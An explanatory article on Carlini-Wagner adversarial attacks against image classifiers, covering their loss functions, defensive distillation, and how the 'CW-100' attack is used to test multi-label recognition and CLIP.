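# Carlini-Wagner attacks and the testing of multi-label image recognition

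## What is a multi-label image recogniser, and what does it mean to attack one?

The Carlini-Wagner attacks are methods for finding a very small change to an image that makes a neural network misclassify it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three of them and proposed them as a benchmark for networks meant to resist such changes. They designed the attacks for classifiers that give each image exactly one label. Many recognisers give an image several labels, and recent papers test these too, using a 100-step version of the attack called CW-100.

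In practice, images usually have several labels. A photo-tagging service may tag one holiday picture with "beach", "dog" and "sunset", a chest X-ray can show more than one disease, and a driving scene contains cars, pedestrians and signs. An attacker who removes only the pedestrian label from the driving scene has done serious harm, but a test that assumes one label per image cannot measure it.

### One label or several

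Take a street photograph with a car, a person and a bicycle in it. A network turns the pixels into one raw score for every label on its list, and researchers call these raw scores logits. A single-label classifier then passes the logits z₁ … zₘ through a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest one. For the street photograph it outputs only "car", even if the logit for "person" is also high. Because the probabilities add up to 1, one can rise only if others fall. *SIDE* (2025), a paper on explainable classifiers, notes that adding a constant to all the logits leaves the softmax output unchanged, which ties every label's score to all the others.

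A multi-label recogniser usually replaces softmax with a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and applies it to each logit separately. The task then falls apart into independent yes-or-no questions, one per label, a construction that *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes as typical in its account of medical image classification. With some invented logits for the street photograph, the two functions give quite different pictures:

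| Label | Logit | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 4 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| person | 3 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| bicycle | 1 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| dog | −3 | under 0.01 | 0.05 |

The recogniser then turns the scores into a list of labels. It can accept every label whose score is above a threshold. The simplest threshold is 0.5 after the sigmoid, equivalent to a logit of 0, which returns car, person and bicycle here. A single threshold works badly when some labels are much rarer than others, so *SRCWDNet* (2026), a system for labelling satellite and aerial scenes, picks one for each label by trying a grid of values on held-out images and keeping the one with the best balance of precision and recall.

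The other common rule, called top-k, returns the k highest-scoring labels, whatever their scores, and k is often 3. It needs no calibration, but it restores some of the competition between labels that the sigmoids had removed. Suppose an attacker raises the logit for "dog" from −3 to 2 without changing any other logit. The threshold rule now returns four labels, three of them right. The top-3 rule returns car, person and dog, and omits bicycle even though the score for bicycle hasn't changed.

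Most tests use photographs from three collections. PASCAL VOC has 20 labels for everyday things such as cars, people and animals. MS-COCO has 80 labels. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered its pictures partly by searching for pairs like "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone tends to return pictures of a large dog in the middle of the frame. NUS-WIDE has 81 labels on about 270,000 images from the photo site Flickr, and *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning* (2025) notes that these labels range from objects to scenes like "birthday party" and even "happiness".

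The choice of rule depends on how many labels the images usually have. *Adapting Dense Vision-Language Relationships for Multi-label Classification with Partial Label* (2026) gives an average of 1.4 labels per image for the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC and 2.9 for MS-COCO. A top-3 rule is therefore a reasonable fit for MS-COCO, but on PASCAL VOC more than half of the labels it picks must be wrong, even with a perfect recogniser and no attacker.

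### CLIP as a multi-label recogniser

Much of the recent testing concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained without a fixed list of labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and trained two networks together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. At each training step, they took a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of true pairs pointed in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs did not. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

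To recognise things with CLIP, a user writes a short prompt for each label, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and runs it through the text encoder. If v is the image's vector and tₖ the vector for label k, both scaled to length 1, the logit is

zₖ = ⟨v, tₖ⟩ / τ

where ⟨v, tₖ⟩ is the cosine similarity and τ, the temperature, is a small number learned in training that spreads the similarities out. Radford and colleagues capped the spreading at a factor of 100. At that factor, cosines of 0.28 and 0.25 become logits of 28 and 25, and softmax turns the gap into odds of about twenty to one. This was enough for 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard single-label test with 1,000 classes, without any use of ImageNet's own 1.28 million training examples.

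Keeping the k best labels instead of only the top one turns CLIP into a multi-label recogniser with no further training. The temperature and softmax do not change the order of the labels, so the top-k list is the same with or without them. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, score CLIP and several hardened versions of it this way, using the top three labels on MS-COCO.

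Plain CLIP is a makeshift multi-label recogniser, though, and a fairly weak one even before anyone attacks it. *LoCo* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that its mean average precision (mAP, a score for how well each label ranks the images that contain it above the rest) is 79.1% on PASCAL VOC, 55.0% on MS-COCO and 40.6% on NUS-WIDE. The paper attributes part of this weakness to having one vector represent the whole scene, which brings the scores of correct and incorrect labels closer together as a picture contains more things.

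Softmax sharpens differences between labels, but it also makes labels compete when both are true, as with "clouds" and "sky" or "animal" and "dog". Some competition still helps when an image has many labels. In their system, which scores small regions of the image before combining them, Li and colleagues got an average F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 53.1% with raw scores, 56.6% with softmax over all labels, and 58.5% when each label competed only with labels that cannot describe the same region.

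### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model labels it incorrectly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a bus.

The definitions of untargeted and targeted attacks are less clear-cut when an image has several labels. An image with 80 yes-or-no labels has 2⁸⁰ possible answers, and all but one contain a mistake. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2019) count an untargeted attack as successful if at least one label is wrong. In their targeted attack, the attacker chooses one set of labels to flip and another to keep unchanged. Their example is a spammer whose picture must avoid the spam label but keep the scenery label,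 so that the system recommends it to people who like scenery.

The literature mostly measures how slight a change is with one of three norms of the difference between the two images. The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. These norms can give very different results for the same edit. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image, scaled from 0 to 1, shifts by one grey level (1/255), all 50,176 pixels change, the L2 distance is about 1.5, and the L∞ distance is 0.004. If one black pixel turns white instead, a single pixel changes, the L2 distance is about 1.7, and the L∞ distance is 1, the maximum. The two edits are nearly the same size in L2, but a viewer could hardly see the first and might well notice the second.

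Carlini and Wagner wrote that none of the three distance measures (L0, L2 and L∞) perfectly captures what people notice, and they built one attack for each. Most of the multi-label tests on CLIP use L∞. The tester sets a budget, ε, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to that amount. Lu and colleagues use budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, or one, two and four grey levels. These budgets are small, but Carlini and Wagner had already made a standard ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

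Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and see the answers, or has to craft the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. The difference in success can be large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against attacks crafted on other models. Robustness tests generally assume white-box access, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance stops working once the weights leak or someone builds a good substitute.

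### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse among white-box attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and y is its correct label. L is a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that would raise the loss and the size of the effect. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to a distance of ε. With ε at 4/255 and α at 1/255, a pixel value that keeps moving in one direction reaches this limit in four steps. Later steps can still reverse its direction, because the gradient changes as the image does.

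The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε. It works well only if the loss rises in a nearly straight line across the whole budget. PGD recomputes the direction at each step, so it works better when the loss curves, although it can still stop at a local peak. To test how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points inside the budget around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images but at very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested only small images with one label each and one loss, cross-entropy, so their results are weak evidence about an 80-label task.

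The attacker can choose the loss L, and the choice matters a good deal. Carlini and Wagner's main contribution was a loss that compares logits directly. Their original attacks also look for the smallest change to the image that makes the attack succeed, whereas PGD increases the loss as much as it can within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

### What a failed attack proves

Suppose PGD with a budget of 1/255 fools a classifier on 40 out of 100 images. Anyone can confirm those 40 mistakes by running the altered images through the network. For the other 60, either no change within the budget would fool the network, or one would and PGD missed it. The classifier's robust accuracy, the share of images it gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget, is therefore at most 60%. If another attack fools it on 15 of the remaining 60, this upper bound drops to 45%. More attacks can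 lower the bound but never raise it. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, recommends taking the classifier's worst result on each image across all attacks before averaging.

Attacks give an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every change within the budget. Carlini and Wagner considered this much harder to obtain in practice.

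Tests have often greatly overestimated how robust a network is. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to catch weak attacks. They keep all of a network's layers except the last and train a new final layer to separate mildly altered copies of an image from copies altered as much as the attack is allowed. This guarantees that the modified network has an adversarial example, which a competent attack should find. They applied this test to thirteen published defences, using the attacks from the original papers, and the attack failed in eleven cases. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

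A model's score after an attack is an upper bound on its score against the best possible attacker, which may be much lower. Even when this bound is correct, it is only an average. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure like "90% robust accuracy" at 4/255 carries no information about the images that are easiest to attack, some of which may be misclassified at a far smaller perturbation budget. The same reasoning applies to multi-label recognisers, which are usually scored by mAP or a top-k measure.

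## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack find a small change that works?

Carlini and Wagner developed their attacks to test a defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They suspected that the defended networks were about as easy to fool as before and that the older attacks had got stuck. To prove it, they needed a more dependable search, which they built first for the L2 norm and then adapted to L0 and L∞.

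### From a condition to a penalty

Let x be the original image, δ the change, and t the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attack has to solve this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the network labels x + δ as t, and every value in x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Gradient descent cannot deal with the labelling condition in this form. The label stays the same under most small changes and then switches all at once, so there is no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a function f that changes gradually with the pixels and is zero or less exactly when the network outputs t. They then added f to the quantity being minimised, as a penalty. In the L2 attack, this gives:

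minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets how heavily failure is penalized relative to the size of the change. If c is very small, the best solution leaves the image almost unchanged, and the attack fails. If c is very large, the size of the change hardly counts. The researchers who first described adversarial examples had already used a penalty of this kind, with cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the target label's probability) as f.

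### Seven candidates for f

Many functions could serve as f, and Carlini and Wagner compared seven. The most effective was f₆, which uses the logits Z directly:

f₆(x′) = max( max of Z(x′)ᵢ over i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ, 0 )

The margin loss, f₆, is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit, or 0 if that difference is negative. In the street photograph from the previous section, "car" had the highest logit, 4, and "dog" had −3. If the target is "dog", f₆ is 4 − (−3) = 7. The candidate f₂ has the same form but uses the softmax probabilities, so it is about 0.70 here.

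The comparison used 1,000 instances from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each image and each objective, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value. Some wrong labels are easier to reach than others (a 7 is easier to turn into a 1 than into a 6), so they reported results for the easiest wrong label for each image (best case), a random one (average case) and the hardest (worst case). Each cell below gives the success rate, with the average L2 size of the successful changes in brackets.

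| Objective | Built from | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | cross-entropy for the target | 100% (2.46) | 100% (4.35) | 100% (7.76) |
| f₂ | gap between probabilities | 80% (4.55) | 44% (3.22) | 18% (2.93) |
| f₃ | smoothed version of f₂ | 77% (4.54) | 44% (3.47) | 17% (3.09) |
| f₄ | target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 86% (5.01) | 55% (4.03) | 24% (3.55) |
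| f₅ | another logarithm of the target's probability | 100% (1.97) | 100% (3.58) | 100% (6.42) |
| f₆ | gap between logits | 100% (1.94) | 100% (3.47) | 100% (6.03) |
| f₇ | smoothed version of f₆ | 100% (1.96) | 100% (3.53) | 100% (6.20) |

The small average changes for f₂, f₃ and f₄ in the worst case are misleading because they leave out failed attacks. For f₂, the average of 2.93 covers only the 18% of images on which the attack succeeded.

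The rows for f₁ and f₅ also need caution. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) admitted that two of the seven formulas were wrong but did not specify which. The printed f₅ contains the logarithm of 2p − 2, which is undefined because p is a probability and 2p − 2 is therefore never positive. The printed f₁ has its sign reversed, so minimising it would make the target less likely. *Initial Query* (2024), a test question for language models on Carlini's website, asks which formulas are wrong and rejects both "f₅ alone" and "f₄ and f₅", which fits this reading. Carlini left open whether the mistakes also affected how well the objectives worked. The formula for f₆ is correct.

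### Why probabilities make a poor guide

The two gap objectives, f₂ and f₆, have the same test for success, because softmax keeps the labels in the same order. They differ in the slope the search follows before it succeeds.

Suppose a confident network gives the target a logit 14 below that of the correct label. Softmax then assigns the target a probability of less than one in a million. If a change to the image narrows the gap from 14 to 13, f₆ falls by 1, but f₂ falls by only about 0.000003, so a search that uses f₂ registers almost no progress.

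Carlini and Wagner checked this on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They moved in a straight line from each image to an adversarial example and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). Its probability therefore followed an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. They estimated that the gradient of a probability-based objective was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

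No single value of c works both inside and outside the flat region. To start the search moving, c has to be about a million. When Carlini and Wagner tried a wide range of values for f₄, the average that worked was 10⁶. But once the search leaves the flat region, a c of that size far outweighs the distance term, so the search moves towards the target label however much that alters the image. The slope of a logit gap stays roughly the same throughout the search, so one value of c can balance the two terms.

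Carlini and Wagner also applied this explanation to cross-entropy, but it is less convincing there. The logarithm in cross-entropy undoes the exponential in softmax, so narrowing the gap from 14 to 13 lowers the target's cross-entropy by nearly 1, about as much as it lowers f₆. This agrees with the table, in which f₁ never failed, although its changes were 25% to 29% larger than those of f₆. Cross-entropy does become nearly flat in an untargeted attack, which pushes down the correct label instead of pulling up a chosen one. Its slope with respect to the correct label's logit is 1 − p, where p is that label's probability, so the slope is close to zero when p is close to 1.

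### Choosing c

A simplified network shows what c does. Suppose the target trails by 2 logits and the gap's gradient is the same everywhere nearby, with a length of 4. A change of L2 length r in the best direction then narrows the gap by 4r, so the smallest change that works has length 2/4 = 0.5.

The attack minimises r² + c(2 − 4r) while the gap, 2 − 4r, is positive. The slope is 2r − 4c, so the search stops at r = 2c. If c is 0.1, it stops at a length of 0.2 with a gap of 1.2 remaining, and the attack fails. The gap closes at a length of 0.5, so the smallest c that works is 0.25. Larger values of c give the same length in this example, because f₆ is zero once the gap closes and only the distance term remains.

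A large c works less well on real networks because the first steps overshoot, and the search can settle on an adversarial example that is farther from the original image than necessary. On MNIST, the attack with f₆ rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a change within 5% of the best one found for any c, and in 98% of cases the change was within 30% of the best.

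The attack therefore looks for the smallest c that works for each image. The code in *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) starts at 0.001 and multiplies c by ten after each failure. After the first success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that has failed and the smallest that has worked. In the simplified network, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 fail and 1 succeeds. The search then tries 0.55 (succeeds), 0.325 (succeeds), 0.2125 (fails), 0.269 (succeeds) and 0.241 (fails). These nine rounds are the default limit, and each allows up to 10,000 steps of descent. The code keeps the smallest successful change found at any step in any round.

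Some later versions leave out this search. Torchattacks, a library of attacks, omits it to save time and uses c = 1 by default. That would be enough for the simplified network above. But if the gap's gradient had a length of 1 instead of 4, the attack would need a change of length 2 and a c of at least 4. With c fixed at 1, it would stop at a change of length 0.5 and fail, even though a larger c would find an adversarial example.

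### Keeping the pixels valid

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. PGD ensures this by clipping them after every step. Carlini and Wagner worried that this would interfere with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps, because clipping changes the image in a way those optimisers don't account for. Another method is to leave the values unrestricted and clip them only inside f. But if a value rises well above 1, small changes to it no longer affect the clipped image, so the gradient is zero and does not push the value back into range.

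They settled on a change of variables. For each pixel value, the attack adjusts a number w that may be anything at all, and calculates the pixel as

x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a mid-grey of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98.

Using tanh mattered much less than the choice of f. With f₆ and random targets, the average change was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside f. By this measure, tanh was no better than clipping after each step, which is the simple projection that PGD uses.

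Carlini and Wagner used Adam for the descent, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. Ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. Any of these methods can stop at a local minimum, so the attack can restart from random points around the original image, no farther from it than the best adversarial example so far.

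The last step is rounding. The search treats pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. This mattered little for earlier attacks. If an attack moves pixels by 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, rounding rarely affects the outcome. Carlini and Wagner's changes were far smaller. With random targets on ImageNet, their average L2 change was 0.96. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values in an image, that would move each value by less than half a grey level, and rounding would erase the whole change. Real changes are uneven, but rounding can still easily push an image back if it is only just over the decision boundary. When rounding spoiled an attack, Carlini and Wagner repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this never failed. All their success rates are for images after rounding.

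### The confidence parameter

With f₆ the attack can stop as soon as the target draws level with the best other label. Such an image barely fools the network, and may not fool a slightly different one. The final version of the loss therefore has an adjustable floor:

f(x′) = max( max of Z(x′)ᵢ over i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The confidence parameter, κ, is the lead the target must have before increasing that lead stops lowering the loss. A κ of 0 gives f₆ again, and Carlini and Wagner used this value for their main results. In the simplified network, a κ of 2 means the attack has to shift the difference in logits by 4 instead of 2. This doubles the length of the change from 0.5 to 1, and the smallest c that achieves it from 0.25 to 0.5.

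A larger κ is mainly useful for attacking one network with images made to fool another. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data, attacked one, and tried the altered images on the other. The share of images that also fooled the second network rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100% at a κ of about 20.

κ is measured in logits, so the same value can be a large margin on one network and a small one on another. At CLIP's maximum logit scale of 100, a lead of 20 logits is a difference of only 0.2 in cosine similarity.

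Carlini and Wagner's paper deals only with targeted attacks. The code also has an untargeted version, in which the loss is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, with the same kind of floor. This version lets the attack produce whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, but it assumes exactly one label is correct. Both versions work on logits, so Carlini (2016) tells users to supply the network without its softmax layer.

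### The L0 and L∞ attacks

The L0 norm is the same whether a pixel changes by a little or a lot, so it has no useful gradient. The L0 attack instead eliminates pixels one at a time. It first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed to the attack's success. It resets the pixel with the lowest estimate to its original value, freezes it there, and runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful image.

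Carlini and Wagner found that a simpler rule, freezing the pixel that changed least, left 1.5 times as many altered pixels as their method. Their method still does not guarantee the smallest possible set, because a pixel frozen early might have been useful later in a different combination. To save time, each round starts from the previous round's solution. The attack also uses a simpler search for c, starting very low and doubling it until the L2 attack succeeds.

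The L∞ norm causes a different problem, because its gradient acts only on the pixel value that has changed most. Suppose one value has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The distance term pushes the first down and has no effect on the second, while f may be pushing both up. After one step, the changes might be 0.49 and 0.50. The distance term then acts only on the second, and the next step brings back the original values. Plain gradient descent can alternate between these two states indefinitely without reducing both changes.

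Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a limit τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max( |δᵢ| − τ, 0 )

The attack now pushes down all the large changes at once. The limit, τ, starts at 1, which allows any change. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from its current solution. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. Getting from 1 to 4/255, the largest budget in the CLIP tests by Lu and colleagues, takes 40 reductions.

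### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the defence that prompted this work. The defence trains two networks of the same size. During training, each divides its logits by a temperature T, for instance 100, before applying softmax. The first network learns from ordinary labels, and the second learns from the first one's probabilities, such as 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one". After training, the second network runs at a temperature of 1, which leaves its logits unchanged.

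Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut the success of an attack from 95% to less than 0.5% on one of their networks. They attributed the protection to a reduction, by a factor of 10³⁰, in the gradients an attacker would use. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

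Carlini and Wagner attributed the tiny gradients to large logits. A network that has to give confident answers after dividing its logits by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. They found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. If two labels have logits that are 2 apart, the weaker one gets a probability of 12%. If the logits are 200 apart, its probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. An attack that follows this gradient cannot move, wherever the decision boundary is.

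The margin loss avoids the problem because it never computes the probabilities. Large logits only make its gradient larger, and the search for c compensates for that. On distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, all three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image.

Carlini and Wagner also varied the temperature, T, from 1 to 100. In the original experiments on MNIST, the older attack's success rate had dropped from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, and they saw the same rapid decline when they repeated the test. But with their L2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no relation to temperature (the correlation was −0.05), so a higher temperature disabled the older attack without making the network harder to fool.

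As a further check, Carlini and Wagner crafted images on an undefended network and tried them on one defended by distillation, which requires no gradient from the defended network. Nearly all the images fooled it once κ reached 40, twice the value needed for images to transfer between two undefended networks.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had "added almost no value". This is fair for MNIST, where the average L2 change for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.60. But a change of 0.60 is still only about three grey levels per value if spread evenly, and the network had no defence against it.

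Distillation can also be broken without the new loss. A month before the main paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, took an existing attack, shrunk the logits before softmax and made two other small changes. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a simple targeted gradient-sign attack also gets past the defence, and attributes this to having a target rather than to the attack's sophistication. That fits the behaviour of cross-entropy, whose slope is steep for an unlikely target and almost flat for a label the network is already sure of.

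Some attacks fail for reasons other than saturated probabilities. One version of the older attack on distillation uses logits and still fails, because it treats a rise in the logit of a label that is far from being chosen as equally important as a rise in the logit of one that is close. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again, and they could not explain why.

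Researchers came to call this kind of false protection gradient masking, because it hides the slope without removing the adversarial examples. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a modified version.

### How small the changes were

On undefended networks, the attacks found very small changes by the standards of 2016. DeepFool, the best earlier L2 attack, needed an average change of 0.85 to make a CIFAR-10 network give any wrong answer, while Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed 0.17. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.91 and 0.32. Even when the target was the label to which the ImageNet network gave the lowest probability, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, with an average L2 change of 2.22.

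The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changed an average of 410 of an image's 89,401 pixels on ImageNet with random targets. The leading earlier L0 attack could not run on images of that size, because it compares pixels in pairs and there were too many pairs.

The improvement was smallest for L∞. With random targets on ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L∞ change of 0.006, compared with 0.01 for iterative gradient sign, a forerunner of PGD that succeeded 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the two were nearly equal at 0.013 and 0.014. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a larger change than iterative gradient sign, 0.0092 compared with 0.0078, although the paper's abstract describes the new attacks as "never worse" than earlier ones.

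The L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That speed is acceptable for a one-off test but not for training, where a network may need fresh adversarial examples at every step. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced a faster attack called DDN, says the Carlini-Wagner attack found the smallest L2 changes of its time but calls it impractical for training because it needs too many iterations.

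Carlini has since described the attack as too complicated. In Carlini's view, Adam, the many iterations, the search for c and the tanh device each improved the results by about 5%, but together they made the attack slow and hard to understand. Carlini now considers PGD better because it is simpler, and thinks the main thing the 2016 paper got right was using gradient descent.

Newer attacks have also outperformed the Carlini-Wagner attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest changes found by any of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack scored 62.5%, among the five worst, while the leader, an adaptive version of PGD, scored 97.6%. DDN tied for first place in L2. However,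 the limit on passes put the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because its usual settings call for tens of thousands of steps, and both the descent and the search for c had to fit within the 2,000 passes.

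## What does a CW attack at 100 steps measure, and are 100 steps enough?

Papers on robust versions of CLIP often report each model's accuracy under PGD, "CW", and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The CW attack often runs for 100 steps and is then called CW-100, a name used for two different procedures. One is the original Carlini-Wagner attack stopped early, which still searches for the smallest change to the image that fools the model. The other takes only the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner and runs it inside PGD, within a fixed budget. A hundred steps are very few for the original attack but reasonable for PGD, although the step size and the number of starting points can matter more.

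### Two procedures with one name

The minimum-norm version goes like this:

1. Pick a value of c.
2. Take 100 steps with Adam to reduce ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), and keep the smallest change so far that fools the network.
3. Lower c if any step succeeded, raise it if none did, and return to step 2 until the allotted rounds run out.
4. Report the length of the smallest successful change.

The fixed-budget version, for an image x with correct label y, goes like this:

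1. Start from a random image in which no pixel value is more than ε from x.
2. Find the wrong label with the highest logit, and compute the gradient of that logit minus the logit of y.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises this difference, then clip it so that it stays within ε of x and between 0 and 1.
4. After 100 rounds of steps 2 and 3, check whether the network still answers y.

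The minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and testers usually average these distances. The fixed-budget attack gives a yes or no for each image, and the share of images on which it fails is the accuracy at ε. Distances carry more information because a tester can choose a limit afterwards and calculate the accuracy at that limit, which is the share of images with a distance above it. This works only within one norm. An L2 change of 0.32 could move a single pixel value by 82 grey levels, or every value in a 224 by 224 image by a fifth of a grey level. An average L2 distance therefore can't be converted into an accuracy at an L∞ budget of 1/255.

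The units in a paper's results usually show which attack it used. Lu and colleagues give their CW-100 scores at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, so they must have used a fixed-budget attack. The only source they cite for it is the original Carlini-Wagner paper, which doesn't describe a fixed-budget attack. They also don't state the step size or κ.

### How the fixed-budget version reached CLIP

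Mądry and colleagues were already using the fixed-budget version in 2017. They optimised Carlini and Wagner's loss with PGD and labelled the result "CW" in their tables, which may be how the name came to cover both attacks. They also ran a version with κ set to 50, which they called CW+. Accuracy on their MNIST network was almost the same under both, at 94.0% for CW and 93.9% for CW+.

The value of 50 has stayed in the code. If m is the wrong label with the highest logit, the attack tries to raise

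L = −max( z_y − z_m + 50, 0 )

In the street photograph from the first section, where "car" has a logit of 4 and "person" a logit of 3, L is −51 if "car" is the correct label. It rises to −48 once "person" leads by 2, and stops rising when the lead reaches 50. This formula appears in *pgd_attack.py*, a script for attacking CIFAR-10 networks, and, with the same 50, in *CLIP-Test-time-Counterattacks*, the code from Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) for a defence that alters each incoming image to undo a possible attack. Xing and colleagues built on the code for TeCoA, an early robust version of CLIP. The makers of TGA-ZSR, a later robust version, also thank the TeCoA team for releasing its code, so the same attack has probably spread through much of this research.

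For CLIP at its maximum logit scale, a κ of 50 corresponds to a lead of 0.5 in cosine similarity, while the competing labels on an ordinary image may be only a few hundredths apart. The attack will rarely reach that lead within a small budget, so the loss seldom hits its floor and the attack keeps trying to widen the lead after the label has changed.

In the code by Xing and colleagues, the attack starts from a uniformly random point inside the budget, follows the sign of the gradient, and returns the image from the last step. The function's setting for the number of restarts has no effect, so the attack always uses one starting point. The setting for early stopping has no effect either.

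The step size is often as large as the budget. *TGA-ZSR*, by Yu, Zhang and Xu, sets the default test to 100 steps, with a budget and step size of 1 grey level each. Xing and colleagues give an example command for PGD with the same budget and step size but only 10 steps.

### What a full-budget step does

Suppose the perturbation limit ε and the step size α are both 1/255. A pixel value that moves in the same direction twice in a row must reach the limit, because the range from −ε to +ε is only two steps wide. After that, it can only be one grey level below the original, equal to it, or one grey level above. The final changes are therefore nearly all whole grey levels, so rounding the image for storage changes almost nothing, which is one advantage over the original L2 attack.

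But the attack can't make small adjustments. Suppose the loss depends on a single pixel value and peaks half a grey level above the original. The gradient at the original value points up, so the attack raises the pixel by a full level. The gradient then points down, so the attack returns the pixel to its original value. It can alternate between these two values for 100 steps or 10,000 without getting closer to the peak. Steps of a quarter of a grey level would reach the peak in two moves.

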